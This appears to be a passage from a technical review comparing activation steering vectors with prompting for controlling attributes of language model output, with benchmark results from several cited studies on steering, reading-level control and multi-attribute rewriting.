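An instruction at the start of a prompt gives every attention head additional keys and values to draw on. Suppose a later token gives the instruction's tokens a share λ of its attention. Let o_text be the head's output without the instruction, and o_inst the weighted average of the instruction's values. Setting aside the shift in token positions, the head's new output in the first layer is

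(1 − λ) · o_text + λ · o_inst = o_text + λ · (o_inst − o_text)

The instruction thus adds a vector λ(o_inst − o_text) that differs between heads and tokens because the token's query determines λ. In higher layers, the queries, keys and values have also changed, so the effect depends even more on context.

In the formal letter about the drain, a head might give half its attention to the word "formal" at the greeting, but only 2% in the middle of an invoice number. If o_inst − o_text is (2, 0) at both places, the head's output shifts by (1, 0) at the greeting and by (0.04, 0) in the number. A fixed steering vector adds the same shift at both places, although later layers may respond to it differently.

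Prompting has a second advantage over steering because developers train assistants on many instructions, while ordinary training never exposes a model to an added vector. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can therefore seem an unfair baseline. The comparison is fair for someone choosing a tool, but it is hard to interpret as evidence about how models represent attributes, because prompting would probably outperform steering even if every attribute had its own direction.

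### Choosing better hidden states

Mean-difference vectors are weak partly because of the texts used to compute them. Researchers often average hidden states over text that already shows the attribute. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared this with using the state just before the attribute appears. They tested 20 targets, including mentioning coffee, sounding angry and refusing to answer, on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A reply counted as a success if it showed the target and remained readable.

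Steering vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that requested the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over finished answers. A state in the middle of an angry answer records that the text is angry, while the state just before the answer prepares the model to write angrily. These roles are hard to separate when the behaviour is a style, because each angry sentence also prepares the model to write another. Ye and colleagues therefore added tasks such as giving antonyms, where the preparation ends once the answer appears, and states from before the answer again steered far better.

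They then removed what the prompt's ending contributes by itself. For the target "dog", one prompt contains an instruction to mention dogs, some examples, and a last reply that breaks off at "I feel less stressed with my". A second prompt contains only the last question and the unfinished reply. Subtracting the second hidden state from the first leaves the effect of the instruction and examples. Averaged over many such pairs, the difference gave these success rates:

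| Model | Average state | Minus states from contrasting prompts | Minus states from the same ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 29% | 60% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 35% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 58% | 73% |

The researchers reported the best result over many layers and strengths, so ordinary use would probably give lower rates. When they chose these settings on separate questions, states from before the answer still did better than states from finished answers. Ye and colleagues did not compare their vectors with prompting. The new vector in effect summarizes what a prompt does to one hidden state, so it could transfer part of the prompt's effect without its dependence on context.

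AxBench computed its mean difference by averaging over finished texts, much like the source that did worst here. The method's low score is therefore weak evidence that the concepts lack good directions.

### Removing what other concepts share

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) removes unwanted differences from the vector instead. The method measures how far each concept's hidden states spread around the average of all concepts. It then finds a subspace, often of 32 dimensions, in which the target concept's states spread much more than the others', and keeps only the part of the target's mean difference that lies in that subspace. In the earlier example, the formality vector (3, −1) had an unwanted second entry for sentence length. If sentence length varies just as much within the other concepts, the method drops that entry and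 leaves (3, 0). The program still adds one fixed vector at one layer.

To test this, the researchers built vectors from examples of which about 90% came from one topic. The AxBench score of the uncorrected vector fell by 46% compared with balanced examples, and that of the corrected vector by 12%. They also compared the method with prompting on four tasks. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, with AxBench scored from 0 to 2 and the rest from 0 to 100:

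| Method | Truthfulness | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Corrected vector | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The corrected vector also did better than prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, though by only half a point on personality in Qwen3-8B (86.3 against 85.8). Prompting remained ahead on AxBench in all three models. A plausible reason is that many AxBench concepts are topics, which a reply has to fit in at a suitable place. Steering applies a constant push, which is better suited to a mood or personality that can affect every sentence.

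The comparison favours steering because Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering settings for each concept, but their prompts were short instructions of the form "Focus on incorporating" the concept. A better prompt might have changed the ranking, since prompting made Gemma do worse on truthfulness than it did with no steering.

Steering may also last longer than prompting in conversation, though the evidence covers only five concepts. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were fluent and showed the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the corrected vector, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with an ordinary mean-difference vector. A system prompt has to share the model's attention with a growing conversation, whereas steering adds the vector at every token.

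### Letting the change depend on context

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with small trained additions to the matrices that compute queries, keys, values and outputs in every attention block. The training data are pairs of preferred and rejected replies for thousands of concepts. The additions stay the same after training, but their effect on a hidden state depends on that state and on the tokens around it. One set serves all concepts, so the model has to infer from its input which concept the user wants.

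On AxBench, MetaSteer scored higher than prompting in all six models tested. It scored 1.62 against prompting's 0.97 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.52 against 1.24 in Gemma-2-9B, but only 1.59 against 1.53 in Qwen3-4B. These scores are not comparable with the original AxBench scores, which average the harmonic mean of each reply's three ratings. They instead match the harmonic mean of the three average ratings, which is usually higher and never lower.

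MetaSteer is also closer to fine-tuning than to adding a vector. It was trained on data from the same collection as AxBench, though with different concepts, while the prompted models had no such training. The result shows that training can make a model better at including requested concepts, and that these models can do better than they do with prompting alone.

Jafari and colleagues also compared the average shift that MetaSteer causes with the mean-difference vector for 150 concepts. The two matched most closely for changes to the whole text, such as its language or format, and less closely for changes in, for example, how an argument develops. This fits the idea that some attributes need different changes at different points in a text. But a poor match with one vector does not rule out another fixed direction that would work.

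### What would reveal a limit in the representation

A single vector's score is a lower bound on what the best vector could achieve. Wu, Ye, Xenos and their colleagues all improved steering by changing how they found the vector, while still using a fixed one, so much of the weakness of ordinary steering clearly came from how it found its vectors. Their results do not show that every attribute has a good direction.

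To test whether the representation itself limits steering, researchers would have to train the best possible fixed vector for an attribute and compare it with an equally large change that can vary with the context. If the fixed vector did worse at every layer, a single direction would probably not be enough. AxBench comes closest to this test by comparing ReFT-r1, which adds a fixed vector, with LoReFT, whose edits depend on the context. ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 to LoReFT's 0.70 at layer 10 of the small model, and 0.40 to 0.76 at layer 31 of the larger one. The gap at layer 31 is large, but LoReFT's edits are also more flexible in other ways, and two layers per model are too few to find the best place for a vector.

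Good prompting results are even weaker evidence that a model represents attributes as directions. They show that the model can express an attribute, which it could do just as well if it represented the attribute as a curve or in some other way.

### How well prompts meet a target

The comparisons so far mostly measure whether an attribute is present. Prompting is less effective at controlling how much of an attribute a text has. In *LingGen* (2024), Elgaar and Amiri set numerical targets for up to 40 linguistic attributes at once, such as the number of sophisticated words. A prompted Llama 3.1 70B had an average squared error of 3.11, whereas the figure for two unrelated texts would be about 2.

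Newer models do well on length but not on reading level. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, asked GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash for passages of 300 or 600 words at one of five reading levels. Four standard formulas estimated each passage's US school grade level from features such as sentence length and word length. The average length was within 7 to 12% of the target, with some help from a program that requested extra words at the easier levels and retried when the length was wrong. Only 21 to 32% of the passages had the right reading level.

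Passages at the two easiest levels were about two or three grades too easy, and those at the two hardest were about nine to twelve grades too hard. A program that measured each passage and asked the model for small edits reached the target range in 92 to 99% of cases, usually within two rounds. This second test started from existing passages and used a slightly different set of models, but the improvement is too large to be explained by those differences alone. The result applies only to scores on the formulas, since no readers judged whether the passages were easier to understand. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models need feedback rather than a better prompt, although they tested only one kind of prompt.

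Formality is also hard to control because its numbers have no agreed meaning. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, asked small open models for stories with a formality between 0 and 1, as scored by a classifier. Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters missed the target by about 0.25 on average, while random scores would miss by 0.33. The model had little basis for predicting what the classifier would rate 0.7. With five examples in the prompt and feedback over five turns, the 4-billion-parameter version typically missed by only 0.09. Feedback also made models overshoot, often from a reply that was too casual to one that was too formal. Gemma 3 4B had the same trouble with formality but was almost perfect at producing strings of one to ten characters.

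### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

Controlling several attributes at once is harder still. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length on scales from 0 to 1. They asked models to rewrite each of 64 texts in 32 ways. Every request called for changes to three attributes, such as making the text slightly harder to read and much less formal, while keeping the fourth the same.

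Each error has two parts, miscalibration and side effects. Suppose a user wants difficulty to rise by 0.3 and formality to stay the same, but both rise by 0.2. Difficulty falls short by 0.1, a third of the requested change, so the miscalibration is 0.33. The side effect is the unwanted change in formality divided by the total change, 0.2 / 0.28, or 0.71. This is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes, here 45 degrees.

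The best model on this measure, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side effect of 0.72, about as bad as in the example. Larger and newer models were more accurate about the size of a change but hardly reduced the side effects, and more detailed prompts did not solve the problem. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, so more recent models may do better. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama also made it more formal. Its overall error was 0.40 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.54 when it moved them in opposite directions.

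Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on difficulty and formality alone, which reduced the average error from 0.30 to 0.12. Choosing the best of 128 replies from the original model gave an error of 0.21. Fine-tuning did not reduce side effects, partly because the original model had copied 13% of the texts unchanged, which avoids side effects altogether. After training, requests that go against the usual pattern had no more side effects than ordinary ones, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign of more independent control. But the gap closed mainly because side effects rose from 0.22 to 0.32 for ordinary requests, while they barely changed for unusual ones, from 0.33 to 0.32.

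Prompting now makes it easy to add a topic, switch language, set a format or tone, or get roughly the right length. It is still hard to get an exact degree of an attribute unless the prompt makes the scale clear or a program can measure the result and send it back for correction. It is hardest to separate attributes that usually occur together, such as difficulty and formality.

When steering towards sadness also raised ratings for anger, the two directions may have overlapped, or the model may have learned to associate the two emotions. The same explanations are possible when steering towards difficulty also changes formality. A learned association would affect prompts as well as vectors, so researchers could distinguish the two explanations by using a prompt and a vector to raise difficulty by the same amount in the same texts. If steering changed formality more than prompting did, the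 extra change would come from the vector or the way the program applies it.
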